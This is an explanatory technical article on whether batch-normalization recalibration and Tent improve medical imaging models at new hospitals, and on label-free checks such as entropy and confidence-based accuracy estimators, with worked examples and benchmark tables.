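# Checking without labels whether test-time recalibration helped a medical imaging model

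## What does recalibration change, and what would count as having helped?

Test-time recalibration adjusts a trained neural network to images from a new source without retraining it or labelling those images. In medical imaging, the new source is usually another hospital. A network that accurately detects tumours or outlines organs on scans like those in its training data often does worse on scans from other machines. The receiving hospital can try to correct this by recomputing the network's batch-normalization statistics, a small set of stored numbers, on its own scans. The network is called the source model, or unadapted model, before this change and the adapted model after it. The adapted model is sometimes better and sometimes worse than the source model, and a hospital without expert annotations of its own scans cannot directly tell which.

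How much performance drops on another manufacturer's scanners varies widely. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained diagnostic networks on scans from one group of scanners, then tested them on that group and on scans from other manufacturers, across seven public datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). The average drop was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. One prostate MRI network fell from 0.791 on Siemens scans to 0.505 on the rest. A breast MRI network, also trained on Siemens scans, did about as well on GE scans, though its scores varied widely between training runs. Guo and colleagues suspect that MRI networks lose more than CT networks because of acquisition settings. In MRI,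 the echo time, repetition time and flip angle control the contrast between tissues and differ from site to site, while CT is more standardized.

### The batch-normalization layer

A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, processes a scan in layers. Each layer turns its input into a stack of channels, and a channel is a map of numbers (activations) that run high wherever some pattern occurs, an edge perhaps, or a texture. Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015), puts each channel on a standard scale. For an activation x the layer computes

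y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that channel's activations, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learns in training.

During training, the network computes μ and σ² from the current batch, the few images it is processing together. Doing the same in use would make one patient's result depend on which other patients were in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore fix both numbers after training, at values estimated over the training data. The model arrives at the new hospital with these source statistics.

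The stored means and variances suit a new hospital only if its scans produce activations with a similar mean and spread. If a different scanner changes brightness or contrast, the standardized channel no longer has mean zero and variance one, although every later layer was trained on inputs that did. In *MS-Net*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2020) trained the same prostate network separately on MRI from three hospitals, each time from the same starting weights, and plotted the stored means and variances layer by layer. The three sets differed visibly, most of all in the middle layers. One response is to keep separate normalization layers for each scanner or protocol and share the rest of the network, as *A Lifelong Learning Approach to Brain MR Segmentation Across Scanners and Protocols* (2018) proposes. That works for scanners whose labelled images were available in training, while recalibration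 is meant for scanners that nobody anticipated.

### Replacing the statistics, or mixing them

Full replacement discards the source mean and variance and puts in those measured on the new site's images. Some papers call this BN reset or BN-adapt. The alternative is a weighted mix, which Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, write as

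μ_new = N/(N+n) · μ_source + n/(N+n) · μ_target

σ²_new = N/(N+n) · σ²_source + n/(N+n) · σ²_target

where n is the number of new images and N is the weight of the source statistics, expressed as a number of imaginary images. Setting N to zero gives full replacement, and a very large N leaves the source model as it was. The reason for mixing is noise in small samples. Schneider and colleagues tested on ImageNet-C, a collection of everyday photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage. Full replacement there needed about 8 images before it beat the unadapted network, and the gain levelled off after 16 to 32.

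As an invented example, suppose a single channel has a source mean of 10 and a source variance of 4, so its standard deviation is 2. Take γ = 1 and β = 0, and ignore ε. If the new scanner turns every activation x into 2x − 4, the channel's mean at the new site is 16 and its variance is 16. A patch of tissue that gave an activation of 12 at the source hospital, and a standardized value of (12 − 10)/2 = 1, now gives 20. With the stored statistics, the layer outputs (20 − 10)/2 = 5, a value that later layers rarely if ever received in training. Full replacement gives (20 − 16)/4 = 1, the same as at the source hospital. A mix with N = n has mean 13 and variance 10 and gives about 2.2, which partly corrects the shift.

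The repair is exact because the scanner was the only thing that changed. The same mean of 16 and variance of 16 could also arise with an identical scanner if the new hospital treats sicker patients, with more of the tissue to which this channel responds. An activation of 14, which was two standard deviations above average in training, would then become (14 − 16)/4 = −0.5 after full replacement. That is slightly below average, so a real sign of disease would be lost. Because the mean and variance are the same in both cases, a hospital cannot use them to determine which case applies. Schneider and colleagues' condition for removing a shift is that it alters only the mean and variance of the activations. A shift to sicker patients can also meet that condition, so recalibration can close the statistical gap without improving the diagnosis.

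No single mixing weight is safe either. Dong, Konz and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt*, studied segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an organ or lesion. The usual score there is Dice, the overlap between the predicted mask A and a reference mask B:

Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If the model marks 100 pixels, the expert marks 80, and 60 are common to both, Dice is 120/180, or 0.67. Dong and colleagues trained networks on spinal cord MRI from one of four sites at a time and tested them on the others. The network from site 2 scored 0.729 with its source statistics, 0.704 with an even mix of source and new statistics, and 0.658 with full replacement. For the network from site 3, the scores were 0.340, 0.438 and 0.473. Each set of new statistics came from one image, the noisiest case possible, so a hospital with hundreds of scans would probably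 lose less accuracy from full replacement. Still, the best setting differed between the two networks, which is a reason not to use the same setting for every model.

### Tent

Recalibration leaves γ and β alone. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, change them as well. Their method computes the mean and variance afresh on each incoming batch, as full replacement does, and then adjusts the scale and offset of every normalization layer so as to lower the prediction entropy,

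H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. With two classes and natural logarithms it is 0.69 at fifty-fifty, 0.33 at ninety-ten and zero when the model is certain. In segmentation each pixel has its own entropy, and the usual summary is the average over pixels.

After predicting a batch, Tent moves γ and β a small step against the gradient, so γ becomes γ − η · ∂H/∂γ, where η is the step size, and β changes in the same way. By default the new values take effect from the next batch. A model running Tent therefore keeps changing as patients arrive, whereas statistics computed once on a fixed set of scans stay fixed. Tent changes less than 1% of the network's parameters, but it has a weakness that recalibration lacks: the model can always lower entropy by putting more probability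 on the class it already ranks highest, even if that class is wrong. Wang and colleagues limit this by using the same parameters for a whole batch. On ImageNet-C, Tent cut the error to 44.0%, against 49.9% for recalibration alone. When they moved a digit reader from handwritten numerals to photographs of house numbers, however, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Lower entropy is a good guide to accuracy only when the model is calibrated. A calibrated model is right in 80% of the cases to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Recalibration, despite its name, updates the model's normalization statistics and may leave it better or worse calibrated. AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks cases, so if every score moves closer to 0 or 1 and the order stays the same, entropy falls but AUROC does not change.

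### Good enough, better on average, or safe for each patient

"Did it help?" can mean at least three things, one of which is whether the adapted model is good enough to use. *MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system for fitting imaging models to new hospitals. In one test, on a prostate-cancer classifier moved to a second centre, the source model had an AUROC of 0.479. Tent, the best of the adjustments tried, raised it to 0.508, which is still close to chance. Recalibration can also make a model worse but leave it good enough to use. In a test on a heart segmentation network moved to scanners of a different field strength, it lowered Dice from 0.842 to 0.822. A site that required 0.80 would accept the adapted model, although the source model was slightly better.

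Whether to replace the source model with the adapted model depends on which performs better on average over the new site's patients. An absolute performance requirement can rule out both models, but it doesn't establish which is better.

Averages also conceal individuals. The five patients below are invented.

| Patient | Source model, Dice | Adapted model, Dice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
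| B | 0.60 | 0.78 | +0.18 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| Mean | 0.716 | 0.766 | +0.050 |

The mean score rises by 0.05, but two patients' scores fall, one of them sharply. Both had good scores with the source model. A hospital that judges by the average should switch to the recalibrated model, though patient E was better off with the source model. A hospital that requires a mean of 0.80 should use neither. Running both models and picking the better output for each patient would avoid the losses, but this requires a check that works on individual cases. A signal that tracks the average over a few hundred scans may be far too coarse to do that.

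### Two ways for a check to fail

A check that chooses between the models can make two kinds of error. A harmful replacement means deploying an adapted model that scores worse on the new site than the source model. A missed benefit means keeping the source model when the adapted one was better. Both terms refer to the site's overall score, so switching models for the five patients above would not count as harmful, even if patient E's result got worse.

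Missed benefits attract less notice because nothing visibly breaks. Gu and colleagues report one involving a public network that outlines the spleen, trained on CT with contrast dye and then applied to CT without it. On the few labelled scans used to choose between models, the adapted version gained 0.028 Dice, less than the required 0.05, so the system kept the source model. On separate test scans, the adapted version was substantially better.

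A rule that never replaces the source model avoids all harm but misses every benefit, while one that always replaces it gets every benefit along with all the harm. A low count of harmful replacements is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the rule replaced the model. For this reason, Gu and colleagues also report coverage, the share of transfers (pairings of a model with a new site) that end with an adapted model, and decision value, the mean score over all transfers, using the source model's score wherever that model was kept. Always replacing the source model lowered Dice in six of their ten segmentation transfers and raised it in three, so neither blanket policy is attractive in practice.

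### Judging without labels

Labels would show whether recalibration helped, but a new site seldom has them. A segmentation label is an outline that an expert draws by hand, often slice by slice for a 3D volume. A diagnostic label may require a biopsy or months of follow-up. In *Test-time adaptable neural networks for robust medical image segmentation*, Karani, Erdil and colleagues (2020) consider it impractical to assemble a large labelled set for every new scanner and protocol. They also point out that a single machine's signal quality changes over time, so earlier labelled scans may not represent current ones.

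Without labels, choosing a good adapted model is harder than producing one. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment*, trained over 80,000 adapted models across eleven medical scenarios. A capable model usually existed, but none of the 13 label-free selection methods they tried identified it consistently. The hard part is comparing two models. For example, Schneider and colleagues found that the distance between the stored and new normalization statistics correlates with error on ImageNet-C for both the unadapted and the adapted network. A large distance therefore suggests that both networks have high error, but it doesn't show which has less.

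A label-free signal is a number computed only from images and model outputs and used as evidence about accuracy. The proposed signals fall into six families. Entropy checks treat a fall in the model's uncertainty as a sign of improvement. Disagreement checks measure how much the adapted model's outputs differ from the source model's on the same scans. A third family collects several predictions for each image and treats their agreement as a measure of accuracy. AETTA, a method described in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), gets these predictions through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Plausibility checks test whether a predicted mask looks like real anatomy. Karani and colleagues do this with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to turn corrupted masks back into realistic ones. Segmentation quality estimators predict a mask's Dice score without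 using the reference mask. Statistical alarms monitor a stream of unlabelled cases and go off when its distribution moves too far from a baseline.

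## How often does recalibration help, and how often does it harm?

In published tests on medical images, recalibration has lowered accuracy at least as often as it has raised it. Gu and colleagues provide the most direct count, because they applied full replacement to all ten of their segmentation transfers without trying to select suitable ones. Every model was a U-Net, a convolutional network common in medical segmentation. The table orders the transfers by the source model's Dice at the new site and includes Tent for comparison.

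| Transfer | Source model | Recalibrated | Change | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart MRI, 1.5 to 3 tesla | 0.842 | 0.822 | −0.020 | 0.835 |
| Prostate MRI, another hospital | 0.792 | 0.635 | −0.157 | 0.791 |
| Heart MRI, Siemens to GE | 0.773 | 0.549 | −0.224 | 0.746 |
| Retinal photographs, another centre | 0.744 | 0.483 | −0.261 | 0.796 |
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 0.723 | 0.539 | −0.184 | 0.324 |
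| Brain tumour, T1 to FLAIR MRI | 0.449 | 0.404 | −0.045 | 0.131 |
| Retinal photographs, model trained on cropped images | 0.383 | 0.520 | +0.137 | 0.707 |
| Liver, CT to MRI | 0.089 | 0.385 | +0.296 | 0.237 |
| Whole heart on CT, contrast shift | 0.039 | 0.051 | +0.012 | 0.000 |
| Retinal photographs, model trained on full-field images | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mean | 0.483 | 0.439 | −0.044 | 0.457 |

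Recalibration harmed mostly the models that were closest to being usable. It lowered the score of every source model that started above 0.7. The three models it improved all started below 0.4, and none got past 0.52, a level at which few hospitals would use them.

Tent also harmed six of the ten models, though not exactly the same six. It improved the retinal model that recalibration had damaged most, but it lowered the abdominal model's score to 0.324, far below its score after recalibration. A bad result from one method therefore doesn't show that the other will also do badly, even though both compute new normalization statistics.

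Ten transfers are too few to estimate the rate of harm precisely. Recalibration did harm in six of them, and even if the ten were a random sample of all transfers, which they aren't, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 26% to 88%. Gu and colleagues also ran each segmentation comparison only once. They split the data by image rather than by patient, so slices from one person could appear in both the adaptation set and the test set. The large liver gain did reappear in a separate experiment on the same CT-to-MRI shift, where recalibration raised Dice from 0.120 to 0.391.

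Recalibration did no better on classifiers, lowering AUROC in 6 of 11 classification transfers. Mean AUROC fell from 0.802 to 0.787, and the largest loss was 0.124. Tent lowered AUROC in 7 of the 11, with a largest loss of 0.154.

### Networks that recalibration cannot change

Many newer networks use layer, instance or group normalization instead of batch normalization. These methods compute the mean and variance from each image and store neither. Gu and colleagues tried recalibration on four such models, two classifiers and two 3D segmentation networks, and the scores did not change.

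Recalibration can help or harm networks with batch normalization. Gu and colleagues tested two 3D U-Nets, each with 17 batch-normalization layers. Recalibration lowered Dice by 0.373 on contrast-enhanced CT from the TotalSegmentator collection and raised it by 0.084 on the Synapse dataset. SegFormer, a transformer with a single batch-normalization layer in its output head, gained 0.033 from recalibration and lost 0.576 from Tent. A hospital can therefore tell from the architecture whether recalibration will change the output, but not whether the change will help.

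### Twenty methods on seven kinds of image

Results were milder in a broader benchmark. In *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a U-Net for each of seven kinds of medical image and applied the same 20 methods to a second dataset of each kind. Some of the methods restyle the image before it enters the network, and others push the predicted shape towards known anatomy. The 20 include Tent but not plain recalibration.

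The table below counts the methods that scored lower than the source model, based on the Dice scores Yu and colleagues list. These counts differ slightly from those in their text. The MRI row averages three tumour regions.

| Images | Source model, own dataset | Source model, new dataset | Drop | Methods below source model, of 20 | Change with Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound | 0.722 | 0.481 | 0.240 | 1 | +0.074 |
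| Liver CT | 0.895 | 0.660 | 0.235 | 0 | +0.032 |
| Brain tumour MRI | 0.706 | 0.594 | 0.112 | 2 | +0.055 |
| Skin lesions | 0.928 | 0.853 | 0.075 | 11 | +0.003 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.955 | 0.895 | 0.060 | 4 | +0.007 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.956 | 0.909 | 0.046 | 2 | +0.023 |
| Bowel tissue slides | 0.836 | 0.803 | 0.033 | 14 | −0.014 |

Of the 140 results, 34 (24%) were worse than leaving the model alone. The three datasets with the largest drops account for only 3 of the 34. Chest X-ray is an exception to this pattern, because its drop was small but 18 methods still helped. The low count of harmful results for MRI depends on the averaging, since 14 of the 20 methods did worse than the source model on the whole-tumour region alone.

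A method's result on one kind of image did not reliably predict its result on another. DG-TTA had the highest Dice on liver CT, at 0.850, and the lowest on thyroid ultrasound. SmaRT came second on CT, ultrasound, skin lesions and chest X-ray, but last on tissue slides. Three methods improved on the source model in all seven cases. The one with the largest average gain, SFDA-FSM, replaces the low-frequency part of each image to change its overall style. Its ultrasound score of 0.833 is well above what the source model achieved on its own dataset, so the new ultrasound images may be easier to segment. If so, the drop in the source model's score is only a rough measure of how far the images have shifted.

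Tent lowered Dice in one of Yu and colleagues' seven cases but in six of Gu and colleagues' ten. The transfers probably explain part of the difference. Yu and colleagues always stayed within one kind of image, whereas Tent's two largest losses in Gu and colleagues' study came from moving a CT model to MRI and from switching MRI sequences. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tent also slightly lowered the scores for the prostate and for both heart MRI transfers. The two teams may also have set Tent up differently. A harm rate measured on one set of transfers can therefore be far off for another.

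### Shift severity and batch size

Researchers can rarely vary the size of a shift in medical datasets while keeping everything else fixed, but they can with artificially damaged photographs. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) uses CIFAR-10-C, a set of small everyday photographs in ten classes, with 15 types of damage at five levels of severity. These are not medical images, and the damage changes how a picture looks but not what it depicts, which favours recalibration.

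Recalibration raised accuracy by an average of 12.2 percentage points over the 75 combinations of damage and severity. The average gain was 3.5 points at the mildest level (86.9% to 90.4%) and 23.1 points at the most severe (56.5% to 79.6%). Accuracy fell in 7 of the 75 combinations. All seven involved slight changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, and the source model was already at least 90% accurate on each. At the mildest brightness change, for example, recalibration lowered accuracy by 0.79 points and Tent lowered it by 1.14. The medical losses are much larger, up to 0.26 Dice among the ten U-Nets.

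Guha Majumdar and Saha also varied the number of images used for each set of statistics, on six of the damage types. The source model scored 68.5%. Recalibration raised this to 82.3% with batches of 32 images, 83.4% with 128 and 83.6% with 512, so most of the gain came with the smallest batch size they tried.

### What the harmful cases have in common

The most consistent warning sign that recalibration may do harm is a source model that already works well. This pattern appears among the ten U-Nets and in the photographs. *AdaptMIL* (2026), a study of tissue slides, adds indirect evidence, because it tests training on unlabelled images from the new hospital, a heavier intervention than recalibration. The standard version of this training lowered performance in seven of nine settings. The study's own method improved performance in eight of the nine, and the exception was a setting where the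 source model was already very strong.

Recalibration may do more harm than good when the model still works well, because it can recover only the performance lost to the shift, which in that case is small. It can also introduce errors, because the new statistics come from fewer images than the old ones and reflect any differences in the patients as well as in the scanner.

The pattern is partly arithmetic, though, because a model with a Dice of 0.039 can lose at most 0.039, while a model at 0.8 can lose much more. It also has exceptions in both directions. Recalibration lowered the brain tumour model from 0.449 to 0.404, and it lowered the AUROC of a prostate-cancer classifier that was already near chance from 0.479 to 0.467. On chest images, Dong and colleagues found that Tent raised the mean Dice from 0.829 to 0.930, a large gain for source models that were already good on average.

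A weak shift is harder to isolate as a cause of harm, because a model usually does well where the shift is weak. In the photographs, source accuracy falls as severity rises, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Two of the U-Net transfers help a little, because both took a model from CT to MRI, a drastic change in appearance. The abdominal model still scored 0.723, and recalibration made it worse. The liver model scored 0.089, and recalibration improved it. The kind of shift was the same for both, so the source model's performance was the better predictor of the outcome. However, two cases are little evidence, and the models were also trained for different tasks.

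The evidence on small batches is mixed too. Joshi, Osuala and colleagues (2025), in *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training*, trained a 3D U-Net to outline breast tumours on MRI and applied it to 30 patients from each of two other collections, computing new statistics from each patient's scan alone. Replacing the stored statistics entirely with the new ones lowered Dice from 0.625 to 0.519 on one collection and from 0.659 to 0.628 on the other. Mixing the new and stored statistics gave 0.642 and 0.656. These small differences from the source model mean little with so few patients and scores that vary so much between them, but mixing clearly avoided the large loss on the first collection.

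Yet Dong and colleagues measured the gain on chest images while adapting to one image at a time, as they did throughout. They found that Tent's adjustments to scale and offset made little difference to the predictions in this setting, so their Tent scores mainly reflect full replacement of the statistics. Dice also rose from 0.533 to 0.589 on retinal images and stayed level on spinal cord MRI (0.578 and 0.577). These are averages over several pairs of sites, so Dice may have fallen for some pairs.

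None of these experiments varied the strength of the source model while holding the shift and the batch size constant, so the link between strong source models and harm is only a repeated observation with known exceptions. Even a firm link would be of limited use to a hospital, because measuring the source model's performance on local scans requires labels the hospital lacks.

### Keeping the source model

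A label-free check is worth running only if it does better than always keeping the source model, which avoids any harm from recalibration but also gives up any benefit.

On the ten U-Net transfers, keeping the source model gives a mean Dice of 0.483 and always recalibrating gives 0.439. An oracle that uses the true labels to pick the better model for each transfer would reach 0.528. A perfect check would therefore add 0.045 to the source model's mean, and two-thirds of that gain would come from the liver transfer. A check that accepted only the recalibrated liver, retinal and prostate models would do worse than always keeping the source model, because the liver gain is 0.296 and the retinal and prostate losses total 0.418.

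The harm rate also determines how much a hospital can trust a check's approval. Suppose a check rejects 80% of harmful changes and approves 80% of helpful ones. If 60 of every 100 recalibrations are harmful, the check approves 12 harmful and 32 helpful ones, so 27% of the approved models are worse than the ones they replace. If only 10 in 100 are harmful, it approves 2 harmful and 72 helpful ones, and the share falls to 3%.

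Keeping the source model means missing any improvement from recalibration, and the size of that loss varies just as widely. The liver model stays at 0.089 and the full-field retinal model at zero. In Yu and colleagues' seven cases, keeping the source model scores an average of 0.026 Dice lower than always using Tent. On the damaged photographs, it would avoid seven losses but miss gains in the other 68 conditions, including one where recalibration raised accuracy from 27% to 64%.

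## Does lower prediction entropy mean the adapted model is better?

Prediction entropy is the easiest label-free signal to obtain. The original and adapted models both output probabilities for every scan, so a hospital can compare the average entropy of their predictions. Lower entropy after adaptation indicates improvement only if the more certain model is also more accurate. Often it isn't, especially with methods such as Tent that adapt the model by minimizing entropy.

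### Why entropy might track accuracy

Wang and colleagues designed Tent to minimize prediction entropy because confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones, and because more heavily corrupted images produce more uncertain predictions. If a new scanner has raised a model's entropy, successful adaptation should lower it.

Dong and colleagues wrote down an identity that shows the gap in this argument. Let q be the probabilities that the model gives to lesion and background at one pixel, and p the true probabilities given the image. The cross-entropy, a measure of how badly q describes the truth, is the sum of two terms:

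H(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the prediction entropy. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero when they match. A hospital without labels can compute only H(q). Lowering H(q) reduces the sum of the two terms unless the divergence rises by more, and the hospital can't tell from the model's output whether it has. Dong and colleagues therefore say entropy can be trusted only if the model is well calibrated, and they consider precise calibration infeasible without the training data.

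### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Several methods estimate accuracy from confidence, the probability the model assigns to its top-ranked class. Entropy does not directly give an accuracy estimate, but with two classes, higher confidence always means lower entropy, so both rank predictions the same way.

The simplest estimator is average confidence (AC), taken over the n unlabelled images x₁ to xₙ:

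AC = (1/n) · Σ max_c p_c(x_i)

For a calibrated model this equals the expected accuracy. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so it tends to come out too high. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the difference of confidences (DoC), which uses labelled images from the source hospital to correct for this:

estimated accuracy = accuracy_source − (AC_source − AC_new)

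A later estimator, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets a threshold so that the share of labelled source images with confidence above it equals the model's accuracy on them. It then estimates accuracy on new images as the share with confidence above the same threshold.

Suppose a hypothetical classifier is right on 85% of its labelled source scans, with an average confidence of 0.92, and its average confidence at the new hospital is 0.86. The AC estimate of its accuracy there is 86%, slightly above its source accuracy. DoC subtracts the six-point fall in confidence from the source accuracy, giving 79%. If 85% of the source scans but only 74% of the new ones have a confidence above 0.80, the ATC estimate is 74%.

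Guillory and colleagues tested DoC on a range of photograph classifiers. On natural shifts, such as from photographs to sketches, it cut the estimation error by nearly half compared with the other methods they tried. A version that used the difference in average entropy also beat the older methods but was less accurate than DoC.

The remaining errors depend heavily on the shift. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) compared these estimators on 13 classification tasks. On tissue slides with a different staining protocol, DoC was off by 7.6 percentage points on average and ATC by 6.9. On a second tissue dataset, with training and test slides from different sites, the errors were 3.7 and 2.7 points. For classifiers moved from photographs to paintings, sketches and cartoons, they were 55 and 46 points. Under natural shifts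 the estimates are usually too high, because confidence becomes less reliable as images move away from the training data.

Roschewitz and Glocker's remedy is to count a prediction as wrong whenever the image lies unusually far from the training images in the network's internal representation. This reduced ATC's error on the two tissue tasks to 4.7 and 1.1 points. The remedy may work less well after recalibration, which pulls activations back towards their training distribution whether or not the predictions improve. Scans could then pass the distance check for that reason alone. Roschewitz and Glocker did not adapt the models they evaluated, so they did not test this.

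### Separate corrections for rare classes

Medical data are also imbalanced. A lesion may fill one pixel in a hundred, and a model trained on such images mistakes lesion for background far more often than the reverse. This makes the model overconfident when it predicts background and underconfident when it predicts lesion. A single correction for all pixels mostly fits the background, so it lowers the model's confidence in its lesion predictions, which was already too low.

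Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*, fit one correction for each predicted class. In their version of DoC, class j has its own offset:

d_j = average confidence of predictions of class j − accuracy of those predictions

They measure both quantities on labelled source images. They likewise give ATC one threshold per class and temperature scaling one temperature per class. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it.

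For segmentation, Li and colleagues estimate Dice by putting the model's own probabilities in place of the expert's mask:

estimated Dice = 2 · Σ_{i∈M} p_i / (|M| + Σ_i p_i)

M is the set of pixels that the model marks, and p_i is the corrected probability that pixel i belongs to the organ or lesion. The sum in the numerator covers only the marked pixels, and the sum in the denominator covers the whole image.

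Their experiments covered 310 test settings in four tasks: everyday photographs, skin lesions, stroke lesions on brain MRI, and the prostate on MRI. Most settings used artificial changes such as rotation, blur or altered contrast, but 11 used real datasets from other institutions. The table lists the average error in percentage points of accuracy (skin) or Dice (prostate and stroke). If there are two figures, the first is for a single correction and the second for class-specific corrections.

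| Estimator | Skin lesions, other institutions | Prostate MRI, other institutions | Stroke lesions, artificial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, uncorrected | 20.1 | 18.7 | 35.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.1 / 11.9 | 9.2 / 7.8 | 9.7 / 1.6 |
| Difference of confidences | 15.3 / 14.7 | 13.9 / 12.1 | 4.2 / 1.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 7.1 / 5.8 | 16.7 / 4.3 | 30.4 / 1.6 |

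Class-specific corrections helped most in segmentation, where the class imbalance is greatest. For skin lesions, the improvement in ATC was too small to rule out chance. On the real prostate datasets, only the class-specific forms of ATC were more accurate than always guessing the average Dice would have been. The same estimator was off by 1.1 points on artificially changed prostate scans and by 4.3 points on scans from other institutions, so tests on artificial changes make it look more accurate than it would be in a hospital.

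Li and colleagues designed these estimators to decide whether a given model is good enough to deploy. An average error of 4.3 points (0.043) is small enough to tell a Dice of 0.8 from one of 0.5, but comparing two models is harder. Recalibration lowered the Dice of one of Gu and colleagues' heart models by only 0.020, less than half the estimator's average error. Subtracting one estimate from the other would cancel the error if it were the same for both models, but there is little reason to expect that, because adaptation changes confidence.

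The adapted model also lacks a correction of its own. The offsets and thresholds come from the source model's behaviour on labelled source scans. The hospital can't fit new ones for the adapted model because it has no labelled scans that suit the model's new normalization statistics.

A successor method, MOVAL, keeps the class-specific corrections and combines several confidence scores into one estimate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) report accurate estimates for whole classes, single images and single pixels in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. Combining scores may make the estimate steadier, but the estimate again describes a pre-trained model, and MOVAL does not provide the correction that the adapted model lacks.

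### How a lesion disappears

In a made-up example, a 10,000-pixel image contains a 100-pixel lesion. The source model assigns a lesion probability of 0.7 to every lesion pixel and 0.01 to every background pixel. A threshold of 0.5 classifies every pixel correctly, so the Dice score is 1. The prediction entropy is 0.88 bits for each lesion pixel and 0.08 bits for each background pixel, compared with 1 bit for a fifty-fifty prediction.

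Now suppose that adaptation makes the model predict a lesion probability of 0.01 at every pixel. The lesion pixels' entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.08 bits, but the model marks nothing, so Dice is zero. Adaptation can also fail the opposite way, by marking the lesion and 200 healthy pixels around it, all at 0.99. The table compares the three outcomes, with the estimated Dice calculated from Li and colleagues' formula without corrections.

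| Outcome | Average entropy, bits | Estimated Dice | Actual Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion marked correctly at 0.7 | 0.089 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Nothing marked | 0.081 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lesion and 200 healthy pixels marked at 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Average entropy is lower for both the empty mask and the overgrown mask than for the perfect one, and it does not distinguish between the two failures. The differences are small because the lesion occupies only 1% of the image, so a hospital looking at the average would hardly notice the loss of an entire lesion. The estimated Dice does detect the empty mask, since no marked pixels remain in the numerator, but it is much higher for the overgrown mask than for the correct one.

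Dong and colleagues' identity splits cross-entropy into the prediction's entropy, which can be measured without labels, and its divergence from the true probabilities, which cannot. Suppose the true probability of lesion at one of the lesion pixels is 0.95. The collapse lowers the entropy there from 0.88 to 0.08 bits but raises the divergence from 0.47 to 4.20 bits, so the cross-entropy rises from 1.35 to 4.28 bits.

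Han, Na and Hwang (2025) observed this kind of collapse in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, where entropy minimization often led the model to put every image in the same class. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which covers both medical and everyday images, traces the failure to the shift itself, which causes groups of images from different classes to merge in the network's internal representation before adaptation starts. Entropy minimization then makes the model more certain of the wrong grouping. A common safeguard is to skip images whose entropy exceeds a threshold, which keeps uncertain errors out of the updates but lets confident errors through.

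Lower entropy can also accompany lower accuracy when the model has not completely collapsed. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes repeated runs of DeYO, another entropy-based method, on blurred photographs processed one at a time, with only the random seed changed between runs. One run finished with an entropy of 0.247 and an accuracy of 45.1%, another with 0.241 and 34.6%. Choosing the run with the lower entropy would have reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

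Tent minimizes entropy, so a lower value afterwards mainly confirms that the optimization worked. Entropy is about equally likely to fall whether the adaptation helped or harmed the model, so the drop is weak evidence of either.

### More confidence, same decisions

Recalibration does not minimize entropy, so entropy need not fall, and a fall could in principle be evidence that the model improved. But new normalization statistics can also rescale the model's outputs, which changes entropy without changing accuracy. If they double the raw scores of a two-class model, a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.84 and its entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.62 bits, but every prediction stays on the same side of 0.5, so accuracy is the same. If they halve the scores, entropy rises and accuracy is still the same.

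In one experiment, recalibration improved accuracy but worsened calibration. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) reports tests on ImageNet-C with ensembles, groups of networks that predict jointly. Recomputing the statistics on each batch gave the ensembles the best accuracy of any variant tested, but it also increased their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

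When a model moves to a new hospital, its confidence can be only loosely connected to its accuracy. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on one large chest X-ray collection, CheXpert, and tested them on another, MIMIC-CXR. The networks were almost equally good at detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with AUROCs of 0.855 and 0.853, but their expected calibration errors were 0.181 and 0.100. Comparing their confidence would have suggested a difference between the networks that their AUROCs did not show.

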